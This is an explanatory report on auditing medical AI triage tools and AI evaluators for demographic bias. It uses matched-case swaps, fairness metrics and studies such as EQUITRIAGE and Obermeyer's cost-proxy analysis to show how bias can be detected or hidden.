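Some configuration changes affect the results more than others. Vohra and Ravikiran's results hardly changed when the models submitted their decisions through a software function instead of as text. But when the researchers turned on reasoning for two models, the gap in hiring ratings between Black and White applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, although this test was exploratory. In *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), an audit of emergency triage, GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt gave Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and White men a less urgent 3.05. Asking models to reason step by step consistently reduced such gaps.

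It is hard to predict which changes to a test's form will matter. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested ways to reduce position effects when models sort items into ordered categories, and found that settings that helped in one setup did not reliably help in another. The pain audit also found that results depended on configuration, since two copies of one model recommended different doses.

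An audit of one configuration can therefore suggest what to look for in another, but it can't show that the other is unbiased. If a hospital has tested its tool's ratings of single patients and now wants the tool to rank the patients in the waiting room, it needs to audit the rankings as well. Any audit should use the settings that staff will use. If the hospital later changes those settings, it can start by rerunning the borderline cases.

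## Auditing AI evaluators

A hospital may buy a triage tool because an AI evaluator rated its answers highly, even though the evaluator overlooked bad advice to Black patients. Evaluators therefore need matched-case audits too. These audits differ from those of triage tools because an evaluator reads both a case and someone's answer to it, and either can reveal a person's demographic identity.

### How an evaluator scores an answer

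Most evaluators are general-purpose language models with instructions for marking. The prompt contains the patient's case, the answer and a standard to judge it by. The standard may be an expert's reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. This is an invented rubric for an answer to the man with chest pain:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
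| Tells the patient to get emergency care now | 5 | Yes |
| Lists warning signs such as breathlessness | 3 | No |
| Explains the advice in plain language | 2 | Yes |

The evaluator decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and software adds up the points, here 7 out of 10. Judging whether an answer uses "plain language" is more subjective than checking whether it sends the patient to emergency care, which leaves more room for someone's identity to affect the score. Other evaluators choose the better of two answers or attach a label such as "unsafe".

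*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used AI evaluators. Most of the evaluators scored clinical advice, clinical notes, answers to medical questions or messages to patients. AI evaluators have known faults unrelated to demographics, such as giving higher scores to longer answers or to answers from related models.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies of AI evaluators. The evaluator only tested other systems in 37 studies, was one part of a multi-model system in nine, and produced scores that helped to train another model in three. A biased evaluator could do the most damage in training, because the new model learns to produce whatever earns a high score. Only one study had put its evaluator into regular use, but companies already sell evaluators that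 check clinical notes and requests for insurers' approval.

AI evaluators can also mark medical students. In an objective structured clinical examination, students show their skills at a series of stations, often with actors playing the patients. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) cites a study in which AI scores for this kind of exam agreed with those of expert examiners. However, overall agreement can't show whether a student's name affects the mark.

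### Three identities that could affect a score

An evaluator's input may contain information about the patient in the case and about the clinician or student who gave the answer. The style of the answer may also reveal something about its writer. The writer is often that same clinician or student, but a name and a writing style are different cues and need separate tests.

| Identity | What the auditor changes | What stays the same |
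|---|---|---|
| Patient | "White man" to "Black man" in the case | The answer, word for word |
| Clinician or student | The name above the answer | The case and the answer, word for word |
| Writer | The dialect, grammar or formality of the answer | The case and the clinical content of the answer |

To test the effect of the patient's identity, the auditor needs answers that fit every version of the case. An answer that uses "he" would contradict a case about a woman, and an answer that recommends an expensive drug may deserve a lower score if the patient has no insurance. The set should include bad answers as well as good ones, because good answers alone would not reveal bias in how the evaluator scores errors. For example, a bad answer might attribute chest pain from a heart attack to anxiety and recommend rest. If the evaluator gives that answer 40 out of 100 when the patient is a man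 and 55 when the patient is a woman, it penalizes a missed heart attack less in women.

To test for bias based on the identity of the clinician or student being evaluated, the auditor puts different names above the same answer, using several names for each demographic group and a control version without a name. Each name should appear equally often above strong and weak answers. The auditor can then check whether an evaluator penalizes the same mistake less under the name "Greg" than under "Lakisha".

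A test of writing style has to change the answer's wording, so clinicians should check that both versions contain the same medical information. The auditor should also compare the scores one criterion at a time. If both versions include advice to seek emergency care but only the standard English version gets the five points for it, the evaluator has made an error. A lower score on the plain-language criterion is harder to interpret, because the style may have made the answer less clear.

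An AI evaluator can be instructed to answer as a particular kind of person. Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend giving evaluators such personas, including ones of different races and genders, to reduce the bias of any single perspective. But a persona can itself change the judgements. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), models rated whether the patient's gender was relevant to a case. Llama-3.1-8B rated it relevant in 0% of neurology cases with a female persona, 33.3% with a male persona and 50% with no stated gender. GPT-4.1 rated it relevant in 16.7% with each persona. These percentages are consistent with a set of only six cases, so they are weak evidence about any persona, but they are a good reason to keep the persona fixed throughout an audit.

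### Separating the answers from the scoring

Suppose a hospital uses an AI evaluator to score a tool's advice to matched patients, and the advice averages 80 out of 100 for White patients and 74 for Black patients. The tool may have given Black patients worse advice, or the evaluator may have scored equally good advice lower.

To find out, the auditor removes any mention of identity from the answers and has the evaluator score every answer twice, once with each version of the case. These are invented averages:

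| | Evaluator sees a White patient | Evaluator sees a Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer the tool gave the White patient** | 80 | 78 |
| **Answer the tool gave the Black patient** | 77 | 74 |

The original comparison used only the 80 and the 74. With all four averages, the auditor can split the gap of six points. Comparing the rows within each column shows the effect of the answers, and comparing the columns within each row shows the effect of the scoring:

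**Part from the answers** = ((80 − 77) + (78 − 74)) / 2 = 3.5 points

**Part from the scoring** = ((80 − 78) + (77 − 74)) / 2 = 2.5 points

The two parts always add up to the whole gap. In this example, when the patient is Black, the evaluator scores the better answers two points lower and the weaker answers three points lower, so it is slightly harsher on weak answers.

Bias in the evaluator can also cancel out bias in the model's answers. Suppose the answers for Black patients are three points worse, but the evaluator adds three points whenever the case describes a Black patient. Both groups then get the same average score, and an audit that relied on this evaluator would show no gap even though Black patients were getting worse advice.

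The part of the score gap that comes from the answers still depends on how the evaluator scores them. If the tool writes longer answers to White patients and the evaluator gives long answers higher scores, the 3.5 points may not reflect better care. Clinicians therefore need to score a sample of the answers without knowing which patient received them.

### What studies of evaluators have found

Researchers have seldom tested medical AI evaluators for demographic bias. Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 studies, found in a search up to January 2026, and 13 of them tested for bias of any kind. Only one, which used a benchmark called RaceBias, tested for demographic bias, and it covered race but not gender or socioeconomic status. The review's abstract and tables count this study, although its discussion of future research describes a "complete absence" of demographic fairness testing. Another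 study included demographic bias among its scoring criteria, but asking an evaluator to look for bias in answers doesn't test whether the evaluator itself is biased.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose that an evaluator should be tested on "equivalent clinical cases with varied demographic identifiers" before clinical use. They do not specify whether the answers being scored should stay the same across cases. If the answers vary too, the test can't show whether a difference in scores comes from the answers or from the evaluator.

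#### Two models that rated each other's empathy

In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write short speeches telling a patient about a diagnosis. The 156 prompts varied the patient's age, gender, education, diagnosis and origin (European, African or Asian). Each model then rated its own speeches and the other's from 1 to 3 for two kinds of empathy: sharing the patient's feelings and understanding them.

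With GPT-4o as the evaluator, speeches to children and older adults scored about 2.8 to 3.0 for sharing feelings, while speeches to middle-aged groups scored about 2.1 to 2.6. With Claude as the evaluator, scores did not differ significantly by age group. Neither evaluator's scores differed significantly by gender or origin. Yao and colleagues conclude that the age bias is specific to GPT-4o's scoring. The fact that both evaluators scored the same speeches supports this conclusion, but a significant result from one and a non-significant result from the other do not prove that the two differ.

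Age was also tied to diagnosis. All the children had obesity, and only patients aged 70 or over had Alzheimer's disease, so GPT-4o may have been responding to the illness rather than age. Because the evaluators saw the patient's details along with a speech written for that patient, the study can't separate the effect of the speeches from the effect of the scoring, which the two-by-two design can.

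#### Nine pairs of models

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) varied both the model that answered and the model that scored. Three small models wrote 29,256 answers to invented patients with mental health conditions. Three evaluators (Llama3-ChatQA, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-13B) then recorded whether each answer recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or referral. They also counted false statements and harmful omissions.

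On average, the evaluators agreed little more than they would have by chance. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It averaged 0.118, far below the 0.60 they took as the minimum for human raters. Kappa can be low even when the percentage of matching labels is high. Llama and OLMo gave the same label for tests and referrals 97.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.000 because both nearly always answered "no". For example, if two evaluators each label 2 of 100 answers "yes", but never the same ones, they agree on 96 of the 100 without ever agreeing on a "yes".

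Race and gender made no significant difference to the recommendations the evaluators recorded. The counts of false statements and omissions differed significantly by race or gender for some pairs of answering model and evaluator, but not for others. The prompts may help explain this. The evaluator saw only the answer when recording recommendations, but when looking for errors it also saw the patient's message, which could state race and gender and so affect the scoring directly. Differences in the answers themselves could also have produced this result, and some of the differences in the counts may be due to chance, since the researchers compared many groups across nine pairs of models.

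The evaluators contradicted each other most clearly on writing style. Liu and colleagues compared answers to patients who gave few details with answers to patients who gave many. According to OLMo, the answers told patients who gave few details to see a clinician more often, but according to Qwen, they did so less often. Both models evaluated the same answers, and both differences were statistically significant. A researcher who used only one of these evaluators would have reported a significant result without knowing that the other evaluator reversed it.

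Liu and colleagues recommend using several evaluators and publishing how well they agree. That would reveal a contradiction like this one, but agreement would not prove the evaluators right, because models trained on similar text may share a bias. Newer and larger evaluators may also agree more often than these small ones. The sizes of the differences also need careful interpretation. The researchers discarded matched answers that were very similar before scoring, so the remaining answers exaggerate how often a patient's details change the advice.

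#### "Female doctor" and "male doctor"

The workshop paper *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* came closer to testing the scoring alone. Four models graded answers to medical exam questions, with each answer attributed to a "female doctor" or a "male doctor". The doctor's gender made no significant difference to the grading. All four models were better at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting right ones, with a gap of about 9 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and more than 40 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

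The result on gender is reassuring but narrow. Grading exam questions with one right answer leaves less room for bias than grading an explanation or a conversation, and an explicit label such as "female doctor" may have a different effect from a name. The study varied the ethnicity of patients but not of doctors.

Gillani and Baig found an effect of doctors' names, but the models they tested had to recommend one doctor out of five. A forced choice can reveal a preference too small to change a mark, so their result does not contradict the workshop study.

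None of these studies kept the wording of an answer the same while changing the patient's race. That test would take little work, since it needs only existing answers and a few versions of each case.

### How compressed scores can hide a difference

AI evaluators often use only a small part of the scoring scale. Baek and colleagues had four open models score advice on diabetes treatment for 16 invented patients, with and without a detailed rubric for each patient. The average scores for the seven questions ranged from 74 to 78 out of 100 without a rubric, and from 27 to 66 for the same advice with one.

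The rubrics also made it easier to tell good advice from bad. The score gap between advice from models that could consult reference documents and the rest of the advice was 1.8 to 5.1 times as large with a rubric as without one. If gaps between patient groups shrink in the same way, a 10-point difference with a rubric would appear as only 2 to 6 points without one.

When an evaluator uses only a narrow part of the scale, the gap between groups shrinks. The random variation in the scores shrinks too, so a large audit may still find that the gap is statistically significant. But the gap can look unimportant, and an auditor who had decided that differences under five points don't matter could approve a tool because the evaluator's scores were so close together. A scale with few levels can hide a difference completely. In Yao and colleagues' study, every group scored between about 2.8 and 3.0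 out of 3 for the understanding of feelings, which left almost no room for a gap.

A model can agree closely with human raters and still compress its scores toward the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the clock-drawing test, in which a patient draws a clock face and a clinician scores it from 0 to 5 to check for cognitive problems. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of 597 drawings. But all the models, including GPT-5, avoided the ends of the scale, tending to give a 1 to drawings that deserved 0 and a 4 to drawings that deserved 5. Including 30 scored examples in GPT-5's prompt did not remove the problem.

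Small scoring errors can matter when a decision depends on a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues treated scores of 3 or below as a sign of impairment. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the human score 82% of the time, but it scored only 28% of the drawings that humans had scored above 3 as above 3.

Compression can also erase a real gap between groups, even when the scoring is unbiased. Suppose 40% of a tool's answers to White patients and 20% of its answers to Black patients deserve 5 out of 5, and the rest deserve 4. The true averages are 4.4 and 4.2, but an evaluator that scores every 5 as a 4 will give both groups an average of 4.0.

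An auditor can check whether an AI evaluator compresses its scores into a narrow range by damaging some answers on purpose. If deleting the advice to seek emergency care lowers an answer's score by only 8 points, a 2-point gap between Black and White patients is a quarter of the penalty for omitting the most important sentence, so it is not trivial. A rubric also helps, but if it covers only medical content, a dismissive tone towards one group will not affect the score.

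### Evaluators as instruments in audits

Audits of clinical decision tools often depend on AI evaluators, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of free-text answers. For example, a language model produced the reports of stereotyped reasoning in Purkayastha and colleagues' exam-question audit. Auditors who use an evaluator need to know whether it makes the same errors for every group.

An AI evaluator with high overall accuracy can still bias an audit if it misses more harmful answers for one group than another. Suppose a tool gives harmful advice to 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women. The evaluator misses 5 of the harmful answers to men and 15 of those to women, and makes no other mistakes. It agrees with clinicians on 99% of the answers, but it counts 95 harmful answers for men and 85 for women. Anyone relying on these counts would wrongly conclude that the tool is safer for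 women.

Some evidence suggests that replacing human readers with language models can change what an audit finds. In *Evaluating Differences in GPT-4 Treatment by Gender in Healthcare Applications* (Pan, 2025), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people read GPT-4's answers to medical questions in which the patient's gender had been swapped. Answers to women more often recommended supportive resources, while answers to men more often advised emergency care. When language models read the same answers, their judgements differed from the human ones, especially on errors and on which answer was more urgent. Urgency is central to an audit of triage, so auditors would need to check AI readers against clinicians on that point before relying on them.

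An audit can avoid this problem by asking the tool for a decision instead of an explanation. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, and needed a test or referral. Liu and colleagues' evaluators had to find these same decisions in free text. Ten physicians also answered the questions, and none saw two versions of the same case.

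The researchers changed the patient's gender or removed it, and made the tone more emotional or more uncertain. They then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same:

| Who answered | Average change in accuracy when the text changed |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 points |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

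These averages combine changes of gender and tone, so they don't measure gender bias. But no AI evaluator could have distorted them, and the physicians provide a direct comparison. However, yes-or-no answers leave out much of what a patient would read, so they can't show whether the explanation was clear or respectful.

#### Using a model to study nurses' decisions

In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues in Bordeaux used a language model to study whether triage nurses treat men and women differently. They couldn't ask a nurse to assess the same patient as both a man and a woman, so they trained a model to imitate the nurses and tested the model.

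They worked as follows:

1. They trained Mistral NeMo 12B on records from Bordeaux University Hospital to predict the triage level that the nurse had chosen. Its agreement with the nurses (a kappa of 0.72) was within the range that other studies report between human experts.
2. A second model rewrote 72,444 other records, changing the patient's sex and nothing else. Two reviewers, one of them an emergency physician, checked 500 of these and found no failed rewrites.
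3. The trained model predicted a level for both versions of each record, and the researchers compared them.

Changing the patient's sex changed the predicted triage level in 8.4% of pairs. Most of the changes cancelled out, but the female version was rated less urgent more often than the male version, by a net 1.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 1.3). When the researchers repeated the process with American records, the net difference was 2.2 points in the same direction. The average difference in Bordeaux was 0.011 of a triage level, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider unlikely to matter for any individual patient.

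The study also shows how an incomplete swap can mislead. The Bordeaux records state the patient's sex in a data field and again in the text. Changing only the text made the predictions more urgent on balance, whether the swap was from man to woman or the reverse. Changing only the field made them less urgent in both cases. Since the direction of the swap hardly mattered, the model was probably reacting to the contradiction between the field and the text. An auditor who had changed only the text of men's records would have seen a net 10-point shift towards greater urgency and might have concluded that the nurses favoured women.

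It is less certain that the small difference in the full test comes from the nurses. In favour of this explanation, the gap appeared mainly in records from female nurses and was close to zero for male nurses, which would be surprising if the model had simply brought bias from its earlier training. But the model imitates the nurses' decisions imperfectly, and the test, like any text swap, misses bias in the wording of the notes. Guerra-Adames and colleagues therefore present their results as hypotheses about recorded decisions, which clinicians would need to test before anyone concluded that nurses undertreat women.

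## Matched cases compared with other tests of medical AI

A text swap can detect bias only in how a tool responds to the words the auditor changes. If Black patients' notes contain fewer test results because those patients had less access to care, both versions of a case have the same gaps, so the audit won't detect the problem. Group performance tests can detect such problems because they compare a tool's results for groups of real patients. These tests usually need records of what later happened to those patients, and the tester has to decide which results ought to be equal.

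### Three kinds of equality

Suppose a tool refers some patients with chest pain to an emergency department. As in the invented clinic described earlier, 200 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women are having heart attacks. The tool refers 80% of the patients who are having a heart attack and 10% of those who aren't, whatever their sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with chest pain | 1,000 | 1,000 |
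| Heart attack, referred | 160 | 80 |
| Heart attack, not referred | 40 | 20 |
| No heart attack, referred | 80 | 90 |
| No heart attack, not referred | 720 | 810 |
| Share of all patients referred | 24% | 17% |
| Share of heart attacks missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of other patients referred | 10% | 10% |
| Share of referred patients having a heart attack | 67% | 47% |

A tester could ask for any of three things:

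- Equal selection rates: the tool refers the same share of each group. This tool fails, with 24% of men and 17% of women.
- Equal error rates: the tool misses the same share of ill patients in each group, and refers the same share of the others. This tool passes.
- Calibration in each group: the same output means the same risk. This tool fails, because a referral means a 67% chance of a heart attack for a man and 47% for a woman.

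Adjusting the tool can't fix this. Let *p* be the disease rate in a group, *t* the share of ill patients whom the tool refers, and *f* the share of other patients whom it refers. Then:

**Selection rate** = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*)

**Share of referred patients who are ill** = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A tool with equal error rates refers the same share of ill patients in both groups, and the same share of healthy patients. If illness is more common in one group, the overall referral rates must differ, unless the tool refers ill and healthy patients at the same rate and so can't tell them apart. The share of referred patients who are ill also differs, unless the tool never refers a healthy patient. Alexandra Chouldechova published a proof of this conflict between equal error rates and calibration in 2017, in a study of software that predicts reoffending.

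The same problem affects tools that give a risk score instead of a decision. If the scores are calibrated, their average in each group equals the group's disease rate, here 20% for men and 10% for women. Scores with equal averages would therefore be miscalibrated for at least one sex. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows that equal averages also conflict with a version of equal error rates, which requires that ill patients have the same average score in both groups, and that healthy patients do too. When the disease rates are equal, giving every patient the same score can satisfy all these conditions, but such a score is no use to a doctor.

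A tool can therefore fail one of these tests without being biased. The tool in the table fails two of them, although it recognises heart attacks equally well in men and women. For triage, the most important result is usually the share of ill patients the tool misses, because those patients come to harm. Calibration matters more when a doctor reads the risk estimate and makes the decision. Equal selection rates are a poor goal when one group is more often ill, but an unexpected gap in selection is a good reason to investigate.

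*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. In four studies of adults, AI tools were good at ranking patients by risk, with a combined score of 0.874, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But this score doesn't show whether a tool works equally well for each demographic group. The prediction studies often reported calibration poorly, and the findings on equity were projected from assumptions rather than observed in patients.

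### A tool that passes every swap

Suppose a hospital offers extra nursing support to patients with complex needs, and its software enrols anyone whose care cost more than $10,000 last year. 100 White patients and 100 Black patients need the support. The Black patients have more trouble getting appointments, so their care costs less for the same illness, and the software enrols 40 of them compared with 60 of the White patients.

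An auditor changes the race on a Black patient's record to White. The patient's care cost $9,000. The software doesn't read the race field, so it still doesn't enrol the patient. The swap doesn't change the decision for any other record either, so the audit reports a flip rate and a signed difference of zero. Yet the software misses 60% of the Black patients who need help and 40% of the White patients who do. The disadvantage comes from the spending figure, which the swap doesn't change. A test of counterfactual fairness would recalculate that figure, but it needs a causal model of how race affects spending.

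*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for similar programmes. The study used the software's risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, and data on their later costs and health. The software calculated scores from insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but excluded race. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores qualified automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling other patients above the 55th.

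At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. This happened because the software predicted the cost of care rather than illness, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

The score was nearly fair as a prediction of cost. At the median score, the following year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The software would have passed a calibration test against cost but failed one against health. A group performance test that uses the wrong outcome can therefore miss a fault as completely as a text swap can.

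#### Changing what the software predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the fault's effect. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation used information about patients' health that no software would have in advance. The researchers also trained new software, again without race, which gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the software predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The version trained on chronic conditions was still reasonably good at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared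 with 16.5% for the version trained on cost.

Doctors' judgement corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with the same score would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

#### The amount of data a group test needs

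Few auditors have data like this. Suppose a hospital treats 30 Black women for heart attacks in a year and its triage tool recognises 24 of them as urgent. The tool's 80% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%, so the test could miss a large gap between Black women and other patients. A matched-case audit can give the tool hundreds of cases describing Black women before the hospital uses it on patients. The hospital still needs both tests, because adding matched cases would never reveal a fault like the one in the spending software.

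### Errors in measurements and images

Medical devices can also introduce errors that remain after a swap. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and the devices overestimate oxygen more often in patients with dark skin.

The chest-pain note from the earlier audit gives an oxygen saturation of 97%. When the auditor changes "White" to "Black", the reading stays at 97%, and a tool that gives the same answer for both versions passes. But oximeter readings are less reliable for many Black patients, so a tool that relies on them equally for everyone will miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. A tester would have to compare oximeter readings with blood tests in patients with different skin tones to find this error.

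The input to a chest X-ray model usually contains no demographic identifier that an auditor could change. An auditor could add "Black woman" to the request that accompanies the image, but that would only test how the model responds to the words. Researchers have instead compared error rates between groups, and found that some models were more likely to report a healthy chest when an ill patient was a woman, Black or on Medicaid. This comparison alone can't show what causes the gap, because the groups may also differ in how advanced their disease is or in the equipment that took their images, and the radiologists' reports used as the correct answers may be less accurate for one group.

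### EQUITRIAGE: a model that passes the group tests

A model can also pass group tests but give women less urgent triage levels than matched men, as one did in *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews's May 2026 audit of gender bias in emergency triage.

The audit used 9,346 cases from a Boston emergency department. Each had a copy with the opposite gender and a new first name typical of the same race. Five models assigned a triage level to every version at temperature 0, under four sets of instructions. They gave 374,275 answers in total, including those for 22 cases without a pair.

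These are the results with ordinary instructions:

| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women for each flip against men | Selection gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.4 points | 2.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.2 points | 2.6 points |
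| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |

A flip "against women" is a pair in which the woman got the less urgent level. The selection gap is the difference between the shares of women and men who got level 1 or 2. The calibration gap is the largest difference, at any one level, between the shares of women and men whom the hospital later admitted. Young and Matthews counted transfers and deaths as admissions.

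DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. For chest pain the imbalance was far greater, with 91 flips against women and 10 against men. Before running the models, Young and Matthews had decided to accept a selection gap below 5 percentage points and a calibration gap below 3. All five models, including DeepSeek, met both standards. DeepSeek and Gemini, the two models with a clear tilt against women, had the largest selection gaps but tied for the smallest calibration gap, at 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

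#### How bias and calibration can coexist

An invented example with admission rates close to DeepSeek's shows how this can happen. Suppose the tool puts 1,000 men at level 2 and 1,000 men at level 3, and the hospital admits 580 (58.0%) of the first group and 430 (43.0%) of the second. When the same patients are women, the tool moves 50 of them from level 2 to level 3. The hospital admits half of these borderline patients.

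| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted from level 2 | 580 of 1,000 (58.0%) | 555 of 950 (58.4%) |
| Admitted from level 3 | 430 of 1,000 (43.0%) | 455 of 1,050 (43.3%) |

Fifty women wait longer than they would have as men, but the admission rates change by less than half a percentage point. Calibration depends on the average patient at each level, and moving a few borderline patients barely changes that average.

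Young and Matthews appear to have included both versions of each case, with the real patient and the invented copy sharing one hospital outcome. If so, the "women" and the "men" were the same patients, which may be another reason the gaps were small. Comparing real women with real men could give a different result.

Comparing the models' levels with those of the nurses who originally assessed the patients would not have exposed the problem either. Gemini and DeepSeek agreed with the nurses more closely than the other three models, so a hospital that chose a model by agreement would have picked one of the two that were biased against women. The nurses' levels may also contain bias, as the study of nurses in Bordeaux suggests.

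#### What happened when the identity was removed

In a condition they called "blind", Young and Matthews deleted the line with the patient's name, age and gender and replaced the remaining pronouns with "they". This left the two versions of each pair with identical text, so any remaining flips must come from the model's own instability. The blind condition therefore gives a rough instability floor for each model:

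| Model | Flip rate with identity | Flip rate without identity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

DeepSeek changed its answer almost as often between two identical cases as between a woman and a man, so its flip rate alone would not reveal a response to gender. However, the ratio of flips in one direction to flips in the other was 1.00 for identical cases and 2.15 when gender differed. This fits the formula for the instability floor, in which an effect of a few percentage points adds almost nothing to the flip rate.

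Young and Matthews concluded that all five models respond to gender, because every flip rate exceeded the 5% limit they had set for random variation. They measured variation between reruns only for Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 answers. The blind results support their conclusion for Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano, whose flip rates fell sharply, and for DeepSeek because of the direction of its flips. They don't support it for Mistral. Nemotron is so unstable that its flip rate is weak evidence of a response to gender, although its slight tilt against men was statistically significant. The blind flip rates are only approximate measures of random variation, because removing a patient's age may itself make a model more or less stable.

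Blinding also removes useful information, since age matters in triage. Young and Matthews measured agreement with the nurses using a form of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. With blinding, agreement fell only from 0.598 to 0.584 for Gemini, but from 0.535 to 0.446 for DeepSeek and from 0.436 to 0.208 for Nemotron.

They then tested which part of the identity caused the tilt. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.57 when they changed only the gender and 1.02 when they swapped only the name for another of the same gender and race, so the word for the patient's gender seems to matter more than the name. When they removed name and gender but kept age, the ratio was still 1.25, and they attribute this to age. That inference is doubtful because they compared these cases with originals that still stated the gender, so the tilt may come from the originals.

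The equivalent results for Gemini are harder to interpret. About 18 to 19% of its answers changed in each of three tests, in which Young and Matthews altered the gender, altered the name or removed both. They ran these tests through a different online service from the main study, which may have caused many of the changes.

#### What happened when the instructions changed

A third set of instructions told the models to ignore demographics and judge only clinical severity. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 without reducing its agreement with the nurses, but DeepSeek's hardly changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. The flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction drew these models' attention to gender. It may also have made them less stable in general, and the audit can't distinguish between the two explanations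 without reruns under the same instructions.

Asking the models to reason step by step made the results worse. All five agreed less with the nurses, and Gemini put 93% of cases at level 1, the most urgent. Gemini's flip rate stayed at about 12%, but a low rate is expected when a model gives nearly every case the same level. The other four models had flip rates of 47 to 64%. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* found instead that step-by-step reasoning reduced demographic gaps in triage, so a hospital can't assume either result for its own model.

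#### Which women the models rated as less urgent

The tilt against women also varied with the patient's age. Gemini's ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44, 1.66 for those aged 45 to 64 and 2.13 for older patients. GPT-4.1-Nano, which looked nearly balanced overall, went from 0.80 to 1.68 across the same groups. DeepSeek's ratio was highest for middle-aged patients, at 2.90.

Research on human care suggests a different pattern. In one study that Young and Matthews cite, women under 50 who went to hospital with a heart attack died more than twice as often as men of the same age, and the gap closed among older patients. Deaths and triage levels are different measures, so the results are only loosely comparable. But an auditor who relied on the human evidence and tested only younger women would have missed the skew in Gemini's triage levels.

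### Matched cases with known outcomes

A flip in *EQUITRIAGE* shows that the tool treated two versions of the same patient differently, but not which answer was better. Jarrett and colleagues addressed this in an October 2026 audit of emergency triage that used cases with known outcomes.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a test that used records from emergency departments at Stanford and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the hospital whose records Young and Matthews used. The test paired patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival, but in each pair only one later got much worse. Three open models had to choose which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should get priority. With neutral clinical information, all three picked the right patient well over half the time.

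The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would get worse and checked whether the model switched to the other patient. Such a switch is harmful whether or not the detail should affect the model's choice, because it puts the patient in greater danger second. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that the researchers made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

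Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons for a single model and hospital. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful shift.

These results suggest that an audit limited to race and gender may miss the details that do the most harm. Staff often take frequent visitors and psychiatric patients less seriously, and the models' choices followed the same pattern.

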